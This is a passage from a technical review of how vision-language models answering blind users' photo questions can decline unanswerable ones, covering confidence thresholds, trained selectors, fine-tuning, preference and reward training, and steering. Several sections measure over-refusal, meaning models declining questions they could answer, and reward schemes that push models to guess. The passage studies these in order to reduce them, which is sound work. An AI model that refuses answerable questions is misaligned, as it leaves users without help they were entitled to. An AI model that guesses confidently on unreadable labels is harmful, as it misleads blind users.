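Some recent benchmarks use video, where a label that is blurred in one frame may be legible in the next. EgoBlind contains questions about videos blind people recorded. According to Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, its creators tested 16 models, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and found that they performed poorly. *PAVE* (2026) uses the same videos but rewrites the reference answers to include the spatial details blind people need, because a broadly correct answer can still be too generic to act on. *VIABench* (2026) also includes questions about videos from blind people, but its central task is to warn them about things ahead. Staying silent can also cause harm in that task, so lessons about declining a question may not apply.

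Azim and colleagues tested whether models base their answers on the right part of a VizWiz photo. They hid different regions, measured how much the answer changed, and compared the regions that mattered with the area that people had marked as containing the answer. For two small models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the overlap was 0.45 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model might therefore answer correctly using the wrong part of the photo, which would be worrying if the photo showed a medicine label. But the result depends heavily on the software that divides the photo into regions, and they say that they cannot yet attribute the mismatch to the models.

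Several of these papers appeared in the second half of 2026, but the tests with detailed results used older or small models. Garg and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer their companies' newest models. The best current models can probably read some of the labels that GPT-4.1 failed to read. It is less clear whether they are better at abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* cites work from 2025 in which larger models were hardly any better at abstaining and training for reasoning made models worse at it.

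VizWiz users took the photos with phones from the early 2010s. Newer cameras produce less blur in dim light, but a user can still cut half of a label out of the frame. The photos have also been public for years, so recent models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate their scores.

Someone choosing a model today should therefore run a new test on recent photos, both readable and unreadable, using the app's actual prompt. If 75 of the test's 300 questions were unanswerable, a measured abstention recall of 50% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the unprompted LLaVA from the instructed one, but not two models that differ by five points.

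## Using a model's confidence to decide when to abstain

Instructing a model to abstain gives a builder only rough control over how often it declines to answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) moved the same instruction from before the question to after it, which raised one model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions by 15 points and lowered another's by 8. A confidence score gives finer control. The app computes a score for each answer and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. With the same model, the builder can set a high threshold for questions about pills and a lower one for questions about pillows.

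### Setting the threshold

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Collect photos and questions like those the app will receive, with reference answers. None of them should come from the model's training data.
2. Run the model on all of them, and record each answer, its score and whether it was right.
3. Find the lowest threshold at which the error rate among the answers above it stays within the chosen limit.
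4. In the app, compute the same score for every new answer, and abstain if it falls below the threshold.

With $R(\gamma)$ for the risk on the held-out photos at threshold $\gamma$, and $r$ for the limit, step 3 picks

$$\gamma_r = \min\{\gamma : R(\gamma) \le r\}$$

Only the order of the confidence scores matters when setting a threshold for abstaining, so the scores don't have to be true probabilities. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer it gets right and 95% to every answer it gets wrong is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

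A strict limit on the error rate requires many labelled photos. If the true error rate among answers above a confidence threshold were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 299 of them would be $0.99^{299} \approx 5\%$. So a builder needs about 300 such answers without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the risk is below 1%. If only a tenth of the answers clear the threshold, that means about 3,000 labelled photos.

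### Where the score comes from

The most obvious confidence score is the probability the model gave its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This penalizes long answers. Five tokens at 95% each come to 77%, which is lower than a single token at 80%. Synonyms also split the probability. If "sunny", "nice" and "clear" are all good descriptions of the weather, each may get a low score even though the model has read the photo correctly. Many companies also don't release these probabilities, so a builder using a commercial model may not have them.

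Any model can state its confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), for example, prompts the model to end with its answer and a percentage. But the model generates that percentage the same way as the rest of its text, and may write "95%" by default.

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This would have caught Gemini's contradictory replies about the oven control, but it won't catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as misreading a can of beans the same way.

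A builder can also show the model its own answer, ask whether that answer is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as a confidence score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* compared these scores on its altered exam and document questions. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every score except the raw probability, which required an open model, Qwen 2.5-VL 32B.

| Score | Exam: answerable questions answered correctly | Exam: unanswerable questions declined | Documents: answerable questions answered correctly | Documents: unanswerable questions declined |
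|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 to 5 | 60.7% | 5.5% | 60.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreement among ten answers | 49.0% | 17.3% | 41.4% | 69.2% |
| Probability of "correct" on self-check | 29.3% | 84.9% | 35.1% | 84.7% |
| Raw probability (Qwen) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Stated confidence worked well on the documents but hardly at all on the exam questions, where the model was about equally confident whether or not the question could be answered. The best threshold was 4 for the documents and 1 for the exams, so a threshold tuned on one would have worked badly on the other. Raw probability was useless on both, because its best threshold withheld every answer. The results for stated confidence, self-check and raw probability somewhat overstate how well these methods work, since their thresholds were the best ones for the test questions themselves.

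### Training a network to spot wrong answers

Whitehead and colleagues brought this approach to VQA in 2022 and found that a small trained network gave better scores than the model's own probabilities. They took four VQA models trained on 443,757 questions about ordinary photos and left them unchanged. They trained the small network, called the selector, on 86,138 other questions. It uses the VQA model's internal representations of the photo, the question and the answer to predict the answer's VQA accuracy. They ran the test on a further 106,338 questions.

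The selector must be trained on questions that the VQA model has not seen. CLIP-ViL, one of the models, scores 87% on its own training questions, so a selector trained on those has too few mistakes to learn from. To avoid this, Dancette and colleagues (2023) divided the training data into ten parts and trained ten copies of the model, each on nine of the parts. Each copy then answered the questions in the part it had not seen, and the selector was trained on those results. Using two copies worked almost as well as using ten. The app still runs only one VQA model, trained on all the data.

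The table shows how many questions each combination could answer within a given risk.

| Model and score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL, raw probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| CLIP-ViL, recalibrated probability | 12.4% | 36.0% | 54.0% |
| CLIP-ViL, selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.8% |
| CLIP-ViL, selector trained with copies | 18.4% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
| OFA-Large, raw probability | 16.3% | 53.8% | 75.3% |
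| OFA-Large, selector trained with copies | 32.9% | 59.4% | 77.5% |

The selector more than doubled CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk but added less than two percentage points at 10% risk, so it matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. But a perfect selector would have let CLIP-ViL answer 65.7% of the questions at 1% risk, about four times as many as the real one did.

Whitehead and colleagues trained their selector to predict how many people agreed with an answer, which gave 12.9% coverage at 1% risk. Coverage fell to 6.5% when they trained it to predict only whether the answer was right or wrong. When they instead used the selector's training data to improve the VQA model, accuracy rose slightly, but coverage at 1% risk was only 6.6%.

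### When the photos change

All of those results come from test questions of the same kind as the training questions. In that setting, a threshold keeps the actual risk close to the target. When Whitehead and colleagues used separate data to set a threshold for 1% risk, the actual risk was at most 1.22%.

Dancette and colleagues tested OFA-Large on a mixture in which one question in ten came from AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to make VQA models fail. They set the model's threshold for 5% risk on ordinary questions, and the risk on the mixture was 6.3%. The overshoot was small because nine tenths of the mixture was still ordinary. Comparing the results with and without the AdVQA questions implies that the system answered about 29% of them and got roughly 30% of those answers wrong, six times the limit. An app whose users all send unfamiliar material would see a risk of about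 30%.

AdVQA has clear photos and hard questions. Dancette and colleagues also mixed it with VizWiz, where the photos are different too. When half of the questions came from VizWiz, a smaller version of OFA could answer none of the questions at 1% risk using its raw probability, and 11.8% using the selector trained with copies of the model.

The 11.8% is less encouraging than it looks, because the questions answered could all be about ordinary photos. On ordinary photos alone, the same system could answer 27.7% of questions at that risk, which would be 13.9% of the mixture. The model's accuracy on the VizWiz half works out to only about 21%, so it could answer few of those questions safely. The selector seems to have learned to abstain on blind people's photos, which protects these users from wrong answers but leaves their questions unanswered.

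(Adding VizWiz questions to the selector's training data might seem the natural remedy. Dancette and colleagues tried adding them along with another dataset, and it didn't help, but they tested the result on AdVQA and not on VizWiz.)

The best results on VizWiz itself come from Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*. Their answering model zooms in on parts of the photo before it replies, and a separate, smaller model looks at these crops along with the photo, the question and the answer. It gives three scores: whether the answer is right ($c_{corr}$), whether the crops show the relevant part of the photo ($c_{loc}$) and whether they support the answer ($c_{coh}$). The confidence is a weighted sum:

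$$c = 0.6\,c_{corr} + 0.3\,c_{loc} + 0.1\,c_{coh}$$

In one VizWiz example, a user asked about a can in the foreground, but the answering model, OpenAI's o3, zoomed in on a different can behind it. A selector trained only to predict correctness accepted the answer, while SIEVES withheld it.

SIEVES needs only the answering model's outputs, so it works with commercial models. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained it on an open model's (Pixel-Reasoner's) answers to questions about high-resolution photos and financial documents, then used it unchanged on VizWiz. The last three columns give the share of questions that each system could answer at 20% risk.

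| Answering model | Accuracy with crops | Correctness-only selector, no crops | Correctness-only selector, with crops | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 38.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| o3 | 46.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

SIEVES is clearly the best of these, but even at a high error rate of one wrong answer in five, it would answer only about one question in nine. At the same error rate, stated confidence and self-checks let all three models answer 0.0% of questions, and Pixel-Reasoner's raw probability let it answer 0.1%. Agreement among five answers also yielded 0.0%, and it took about five times as much computation as answering once.

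Some of the "errors" may be good answers that the ten crowd workers worded differently, and newer models can probably read more of the photos. But accuracy isn't the main obstacle. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, a perfect selector could answer all of those and add wrong answers until it reached the limit $r$, which gives a coverage of

$$C_{max} = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

For o3 that is $0.469 / 0.8 \approx 59\%$, five times what SIEVES achieved. Most of the right answers were mixed in with wrong ones that scored just as high.

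Those coverage figures assume the best possible threshold for the VizWiz questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also ran a more realistic test, in which they set the threshold on other photos and didn't adjust it for VizWiz. A wrong answer lost twice as many points as a right one gained. o3 with SIEVES scored 6.3 points per 100 questions, compared with 1.9 for the correctness-only selector. Answering everything would have scored about −59. So a threshold set on other photos can do better than always abstaining or always answering, at least when the penalty for wrong answers is mild.

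Thresholds chosen on other data did much worse when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100, which is closer to what is appropriate for reading a medicine label. At that penalty, with a third of the questions drawn from AdVQA, 16 of the 17 combinations of model and confidence score that Dancette and colleagues tested did worse than a system that never answers.

### Looking for more evidence before declining

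A strict threshold withholds many correct answers. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require some general knowledge, the model BLIP-2 with a 10% risk limit answered fewer than 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) try to recover some of these with a method called ReCoVERR.

When the score is too low, a language model writes follow-up questions about the same photo, up to ten at a time for ten rounds. The VLM answers them, and the method keeps the answers that are both confident and relevant. Another model then judges whether those answers together support the original one. The system gives the original answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

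In one example, the question was which flag had the same colours as a bus, and the VLM answered "U.K." with 53% confidence. The answers to follow-up questions indicated that the bus was yellow and blue, so the system abstained. In another, the VLM was 57% confident that a vegetarian would eat the meal in the photo. It was much more confident that the photo showed no meat, so the system gave the answer.

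With a 20% risk limit, ReCoVERR raised the coverage of LLaVA-1.5 from 59.3% to 72.7%. Risk also rose, from 16.5% to 19.5%, which is still within the limit but means that about a third of the extra answers were wrong. Since the plain threshold had left some room below the limit, lowering that threshold would have gained some of the same coverage. With a 10% limit, only about 15% of the extra answers were wrong, but the total risk exceeded the limit, at 11.3%.

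Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on clear photos, and it depends on the VLM being right when it is confident. When they accepted follow-up answers at 50% confidence instead of 80%, BLIP-2's risk rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The method is poorly suited to misread labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "strawberries in syrup" and described a whole label to match, so follow-up questions could have produced more apparent evidence for that answer.

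A blind user may also have to wait for an answer, since a hard photo could lead to a hundred follow-up questions. The method makes more sense when the photo is good and the question requires a step of reasoning, such as whether a shirt and tie match.

### Reading answerability from inside the model

A confidence score can also come from the model's internal activity. The probe in *The First to Know* uses the model's scores for the first word of its reply to predict whether the question is answerable, so the app can decide whether to abstain before the model writes anything. Zhao and colleagues found that the scores for the next few words were less informative, but those for the last word worked about as well as those for the first. They also trained probes on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. *HARMONY* (2025) combines hidden states with the model's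 output in a single uncertainty score.

These probes need access to the model's internals, so they suit open models. Zhao and colleagues' probe estimates whether the *question* can be answered from the photo, while the selectors above estimate whether the model's *answer* is right. Even a perfect answerability probe would therefore miss the error with the can of beans, where the model misread a photo that did contain the answer.

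If no answer to an unanswerable question counts as right, the two are related by

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{answerable}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{answerable})$$

Suppose a probe gives a question about a blurry package a 90% chance of being answerable. In Garg and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 correctly identified about 75% of the products in flawed but readable photos. The chance of a right answer is then about $0.9 \times 0.75 \approx 68\%$. That is high enough to answer if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but well below the 91% required if the penalty is 10 times the reward.

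The app can choose its reply better if it estimates separately whether the question is answerable and whether the model's answer is correct. If the question is probably unanswerable, another photo might help. If it is probably answerable but the model is likely to get it wrong, a stronger model or a sighted person could try to answer it from the same photo.

### When a threshold is enough

A builder can find out whether a confidence threshold is enough by plotting risk against coverage on a few hundred recent photos from the app's users, separately for each type of question. If the model can answer most questions about colours at a risk that users accept, a threshold is enough for those questions. The builder should then set the threshold on those photos and check it again whenever the model or the users' phones change.

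If a model is often right but its confidence score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the score needs to improve first. This is the case on VizWiz, and a trained selector can help without changing the answering model. The obvious next experiment is to train SIEVES on photos taken by blind people, which Rodriguez and Rohrbach did not do.

No threshold can help a model that seldom reads the label correctly, because $C_{max}$ is then low whatever the score. The user needs a better model or a better photo. A low score also doesn't tell the user why the app declined. To give the reason in its reply, a model needs training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* also recommends training, after finding that neither prompts nor confidence scores were enough.

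## Training a model to abstain

A confidence threshold can withhold a model's answer, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write one. Training can make the model more likely to decline than to answer when the photo lacks the answer, and can teach it to explain why. Four papers from autumn 2026 tested ways to do this. None used a test set of photos taken by blind people, so their results show how each method changes a model but not how the model would handle a blind person's blurred photo of a pill bottle.

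### Where the training examples come from

The most direct source of training examples is VizWiz, whose training set has more than 5,000 unanswerable questions. A model trained on this data learns what blind people's unusable photos look like and what people ask about them, but it doesn't learn about its own weaknesses, such as misreading a label that sighted people can read.

Altering answerable questions is an easier way to get unanswerable ones. UNK-VQA takes ordinary pairs of questions and photos and changes either the question or the photo so that they no longer match, for example by replacing a noun. "What colour is the dog?" might become "What colour is the cat?" when the photo shows only a dog. MM-UPD alters multiple-choice questions by removing the correct option, replacing all the options with unrelated ones, or swapping the image. Each altered question is paired with an answerable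 version, and the main score counts a pair only if the model gets both right, so a model that always declines scores zero.

An alteration doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, paired 100 questions about science diagrams with the wrong image and then threw out 57 of them, 55 because the question was ambiguous or didn't depend enough on the image. Training on such examples would teach a model to decline questions it could answer.

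MoHoBench has more than 12,000 questions written to be unanswerable. In the subset Suresh and colleagues used for testing, a third of the questions are subjective or philosophical, and the rest have a false premise, a vague description or missing context. A model trained on these may learn to decline to answer "What emotion is this cat feeling?", but few of the questions resemble a request to read a label.

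VAD-R, the dataset He and Chen built from unedited photographs, also gives a written reason for every verdict. It has 1,852 questions, 1,226 of them for training. Generating such questions automatically can produce many errors. After He and Chen filtered out questions whose wording gave away the label, 4,066 supposedly unanswerable ones remained, and only 926 of those passed another AI model's check against the photo. The filter may have raised the failure rate, because it kept questions whose labels were hard to predict from the text, and wrong labels are hard to predict.

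Finally, software can blur, darken or crop a clear photo whose answer is known. The difficulty is deciding when the edited photo no longer shows the answer, which depends on the question. Cropping can also teach a model which way the camera should move.

In *Making vision-language models confident only when they should be*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) use comparisons to train a model to be less confident when the image gets worse, so nobody has to specify exactly when it should decline to answer. The method improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy on six benchmarks, with clean and corrupted images. A model trained this way still has to learn which questions the damage affects.

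### Why altered questions may not prepare a model for blur

A model can learn to decline many altered questions by comparing what the question mentions with what the photo shows. For example, it can decline a question about a cat when the photo shows a dog. This comparison doesn't help when the question is "What type of pills are these?" and the photo is a blurred shot of a pill bottle, because the photo does show pills but lacks the detail needed to identify them.

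Of the MM-UPD alterations, removing the correct option is probably the closest to a blurry or misframed photo, because the question and image still fit and suggest a plausible answer. *Dr. No* looks for internal activity that accompanies declining to answer. The activity it found was a good indicator of unrelated options and swapped images but a poor one of a missing correct option. Three of the four kinds of example used in the search were mismatches between question and photo. The fourth removed the correct answer, but the researchers kept only unanswerable examples that the model already declined, which may have left few of that kind.

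Even between datasets of ordinary images, the ability to spot unanswerable questions transfers poorly. He and Chen trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on VAD-R. Its answerability scores had an AUC of 0.93 on VAD-R's own test questions, but only 0.57 to 0.58 on UNK-VQA and TUBench, another set of altered material. That is not far above chance.

A builder should use real VizWiz photos as the core of the training set and add other sources to fill its gaps. VAD-R can supply sharp photos with written reasons, and pairing photos with degraded copies can show the same label in legible and illegible versions. To measure how much each source helps, the builder could train a separate copy of the model on each and test them all on the same recent photos from blind users.

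### Fine-tuning on refusals

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a photo, a question and the reply it should have written. The reply $y$ is an answer when the question is answerable and a refusal when it isn't. With $v$ for the photo and $x$ for the question, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training makes each word of the desired reply more likely. If every example is a refusal, a model can do well by refusing every question, so the training set needs answerable questions too.

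Repeating the same refusal many times in the training data can make a model abstain too often, even when the data also includes answerable questions. Suppose a model can't tell ten blurred labels apart. Three of the target replies are "unanswerable" and the other seven each name a different product. The loss is smallest when the model gives "unanswerable" a probability of 0.3 and each product 0.1. An app that takes the most likely reply would decline all ten questions, although seven had answers.

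Suresh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three methods that learn from pairs of replies (DPO, ORPO and SimPO, described below). They trained three models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 unanswerable questions from MoHoBench, without instructing them to abstain. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model refused to answer.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
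|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on every model, but some replies both refused and tried to answer. The fine-tuned InternVL3-2B did this in up to 30.8% of its replies, compared with at most 1.8% before training. For example, a blind user could hear that a medicine label is unreadable and then hear a drug name.

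Whether the training harms performance on answerable questions is harder to judge. None of the trained models refused when asked to explain what was in an image, and their accuracy on university exam questions changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, which could be chance. But a model can always say something about what is in an image, and neither test resembles asking "What does this label say?" A model that refuses 95% of unanswerable questions might also refuse many ordinary short questions, and these tests would not show it.

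Zhang measured the effect of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, already fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions, on 1,354 more examples, half of them unanswerable. The share of unanswerable MM-UPD questions it declined rose from 54.6% to 87.5%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 87.2% to 85.3%. However, every question included "none of the above" or a similar option, so the model only had to pick it, whereas an app's users don't provide that option.

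### Making the decision before the answer

Work by He and Chen suggests that models need help turning evidence into a decision. They examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-3B just before it replied. A single direction in that activity, found while the model judged answerability, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.92. The same direction still gave an AUC of 0.90 when the model was only answering questions, even though open models rarely declined in that setting. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, also reports that models encode restraint but fail to express it.

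The model's activity distinguishes the two kinds of question in VAD-R, but given the poor results on UNK-VQA and TUBench, this isn't evidence of a general ability to detect when a photo lacks the answer.

He and Chen first tried to change the internal activity directly during training, which raised the share of correct decisions by less than a point. Their main method, Rep2Act, makes the model write its decision first. The reply begins with the letter A (answerable) or U (unanswerable), followed by the reasoning and then the answer or refusal. One part of the training loss widens the gap between the scores of the two letters, $v_A$ and $v_U$:

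$$L_{margin} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - s\,(v_A - v_U)\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and $\gamma$ is the required gap. For an unanswerable question with $\gamma = 2$, the loss is 2.5 when A leads by 0.5 and reaches zero only when U leads by at least 2.

Another part of the loss keeps the rest of the reply consistent with the letter. It computes the model's probability of the correct reasoning and answer twice, once after the right letter and once after the wrong one, and penalizes the model unless the first probability is clearly higher. With neither part, 73.0% of the decisions were correct. Each part alone raised that to about 78%, and both together to 86.3%. With the gap-widening loss alone, 11% of replies contradicted their letter, compared with under 1% with both parts.

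Before training, the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 56.7% of the VAD-R test questions. The published scores imply that it declined about 20 of the 150 unanswerable questions and attempted essentially all of the 150 answerable ones, and that after training it declined about 130 unanswerable questions and attempted about 130 answerable ones. Training therefore added about 110 correct abstentions and about 20 needless ones.

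He and Chen conclude that Rep2Act doesn't cause excessive refusal, and their results on ordinary questions support this. Accuracy changed by at most 0.64 points on three standard benchmarks, including TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. VAD-R's answerable questions are unusually hard to tell from its unanswerable ones. Blind people's photos also include many borderline cases, so the 13% needless refusal rate on VAD-R may be the better guide for them.

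The training helped little with other kinds of unanswerable questions. On UNK-VQA, the average of the rates at which the model attempted answerable questions and declined unanswerable ones rose from 53.2% to 53.5%. On TUBench, it rose from 52.3% to 56.1%.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference training shows the model two replies to the same question and teaches it to favour one. If the label in a photo of a pill bottle can't be read, the preferred reply could be a refusal and the rejected reply could be a made-up drug name. When the label is readable, the model would instead be taught to prefer the correct name over a refusal, so the method can also discourage it from abstaining when it could answer.

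Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model being trained, $p$, with a frozen copy of the original, $p_0$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the guess, even if the guess remains the more likely of the two. Suppose the guess starts with a log-probability 5 higher than the refusal's, and training reduces the difference to 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.55, but the guess is still about seven times as likely as the refusal.

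This may be why DPO had such uneven effects in the table above. It raised the refusal rate by 54 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but by less than 5 for InternVL3-8B. SimPO, which compares replies without a frozen copy, did little for any model. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison of replies, and its results were close to those of fine-tuning alone. Most of the effect seems to have come from imitating refusals. Even after DPO, up to 24.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies mixed a refusal with an attempted answer.

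Pairs can also reflect what a particular model gets wrong. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which covers text-only questions, builds pairs automatically from the model's own responses and includes refusals among the replies compared. A builder could do the same with photos. If the model misreads the beans as "strawberries in syrup", the preferred reply in the training pair would be a refusal, but if it reads them correctly, the preferred reply would be the answer. As with a selector, the model shouldn't have already trained on these photos.

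### Rewards for answering and abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and receives a reward for each. A common method, GRPO, samples several replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The developer has to decide how much to reward each outcome, but doesn't have to write an example answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 0.5, and an abstention earns 1 if the question really is unanswerable and 0 otherwise. A user asks about a half-legible label. The model has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly, and there is a 0.3 chance that the question is unanswerable. The expected rewards are

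$$\text{answer: } 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25 \qquad \text{abstain: } 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30$$

so training would push the model towards abstaining, though only just. (In the remaining 0.2 of cases, the question is answerable but the model would get it wrong.)

The next table applies four reward schemes to this label and to two easier cases, a clear label and an almost black photo. For the clear label, the chance of a right answer is 0.9 and the chance that the question is unanswerable is 0.02. For the almost black photo, these chances are 0.02 and 0.98. Each cell gives the better choice, followed by the expected rewards for answering and abstaining, in that order.

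| Wrong answer | Abstention | Half-legible label | Clear label | Almost black photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | answer (0.50, 0) | answer (0.90, 0) | answer (0.02, 0) |
| 0 | 1 if justified | answer (0.50, 0.30) | answer (0.90, 0.02) | abstain (0.02, 0.98) |
| −0.5 | 1 if justified | abstain (0.25, 0.30) | answer (0.85, 0.02) | abstain (−0.47, 0.98) |
| −0.5 | always 1 | abstain (0.25, 1) | abstain (0.85, 1) | abstain (−0.47, 1) |

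The top row is the usual reward for correctness. Errors and abstentions both score zero, so guessing is always the better strategy, even with a 2% chance of success. Rewarding justified abstentions teaches the model to abstain on the black photo, but it still guesses at the half-legible label unless errors are penalized. In the bottom row, every abstention scores as much as a right answer, so the model learns to decline even a label that it would read correctly nine times out of ten.

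*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a simpler scheme for text models. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$, which gives the same confidence threshold as effective reliability. The scheme requires a way to check answers but no answerability labels. This helps with VizWiz, because the experts in Huh and colleagues' study could answer 43% of the questions labelled unanswerable. A reward based on those labels would encourage the model to decline questions that a careful person could answer.

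Another option is to reward abstaining according to how likely the model was to be wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search online, first estimates the chance $p$ that the model answers each training question correctly. Abstaining earns $1-p$, minus a penalty that changes during training to keep the model from settling into one behaviour. For the half-legible label, abstaining would earn 0.5 before the penalty instead of 0.30, because the model also gets credit for abstaining on answerable questions it would get wrong.

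GRPO can't reinforce an abstention that never appears among the sampled replies, whatever the rewards. If a model abstains on a given question 2% of the time, a group of eight replies has only a 15% chance of containing at least one abstention ($1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15$). It therefore makes sense to fine-tune the model on some examples of abstention first.

*Abstain-R1* rewards a text model for declining and also for identifying the missing information. Jian, Wu and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to VLMs in *To answer or not to answer?*, presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. According to Zhang, their method uses another model to grade each reply against criteria written for that question. Zhang reproduced the reward but couldn't compare the method with the others without the criteria and grading model for MM-UPD. Anyone applying the method to VizWiz would also need to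 write criteria for thousands of photos.

Training models to reason with reinforcement learning may make them better at abstaining as a side effect. *VirtueBench* (2026) found that reasoning versions of several models refused more accurately than the ordinary versions when a video lacked the answer, and attributes this to reinforcement learning. But the versions may differ in other ways, and refusal accuracy dropped for models such as Qwen3-VL when the prompt no longer asked for honesty. On the exam questions in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, adding an instruction to reason step by step to the ordinary prompt changed the share of unanswerable questions declined by little more than a percentage point for any of the three models. Builders therefore can't count on a reasoning model to decline without being asked to.

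### Steering the model while it runs

Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes its internal activity as it processes a question. Suresh and colleagues took the average activity on questions that the model refused and subtracted the average on questions that it answered. With $h$ for the activity at one layer and $d$ for that difference, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

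where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Without an instruction to abstain, refusals on MoHoBench rose by 8.0, 4.4 and 5.2 points for the three models, far less than with fine-tuning. Random directions of the same strength produced no clear increase, so the effect depends on the direction. The steered models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their exam accuracy changed by less than half a point.

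All of the questions used to find the direction were unanswerable, so the direction separates those the model refuses from those it answers. It may capture a general readiness to refuse more than any sign that evidence is missing. A developer could look for a direction more useful for photos by comparing legible and illegible shots of the same label.

*Dr. No* steers more selectively. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It strengthens three features associated with declining to answer and weakens three associated with answering. The change is stronger when the model already shows signs of declining, to limit refusals on answerable questions. The model is LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, an older VLM, and all the questions are multiple choice.

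| Test | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 81.1% → 80.4% | 32.3% → 40.9% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | 78.8% → 77.9% | 65.3% → 77.4% |
| MM-UPD, swapped image | 76.3% → 75.1% | 78.1% → 84.6% |

On MM-UPD, steering gained 6 to 12 points on unanswerable questions and lost about one point on answerable ones. On UNK-VQA, it lost a sixth of the right answers. The harmonic mean of the two UNK-VQA scores was 38.7, compared with 37.3 for the best confidence threshold and 38.2 for steering the raw activity without an autoencoder. Such small differences hardly justify training an autoencoder for a model that doesn't have one.

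An ordinary threshold also beat steering when the correct option was missing. It got both the solvable and the altered version of a question right 41.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for *Dr. No*. If illegible labels behave like missing options, a threshold may be the better choice for them.

### Limiting the loss of right answers

Zhang's own method, ReFrain, starts from how much over-abstention the builder will accept. It leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a linear probe, like the one in *The First to Know*, to score how answerable each question is. If the score $s_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". An app could ask the user to retake the photo instead.

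The threshold depends on how many right answers the system would withhold. With $c_i = 1$ if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, the loss on $n$ answerable questions is

$$L(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i < \tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_i < \tau]$ is 1 when the system withholds the answer. ReFrain picks the highest threshold that keeps this loss within a set limit on held-out questions. If a limit of 0.5% is too strict, the builder can choose another threshold without retraining.

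Zhang compared ReFrain with other methods on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable MM-UPD questions. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CLIP-UP, one of the other methods, trains the model further while giving it a signal from CLIP about how well the image matches the text.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
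| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no loss allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% limit | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| Same probe, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

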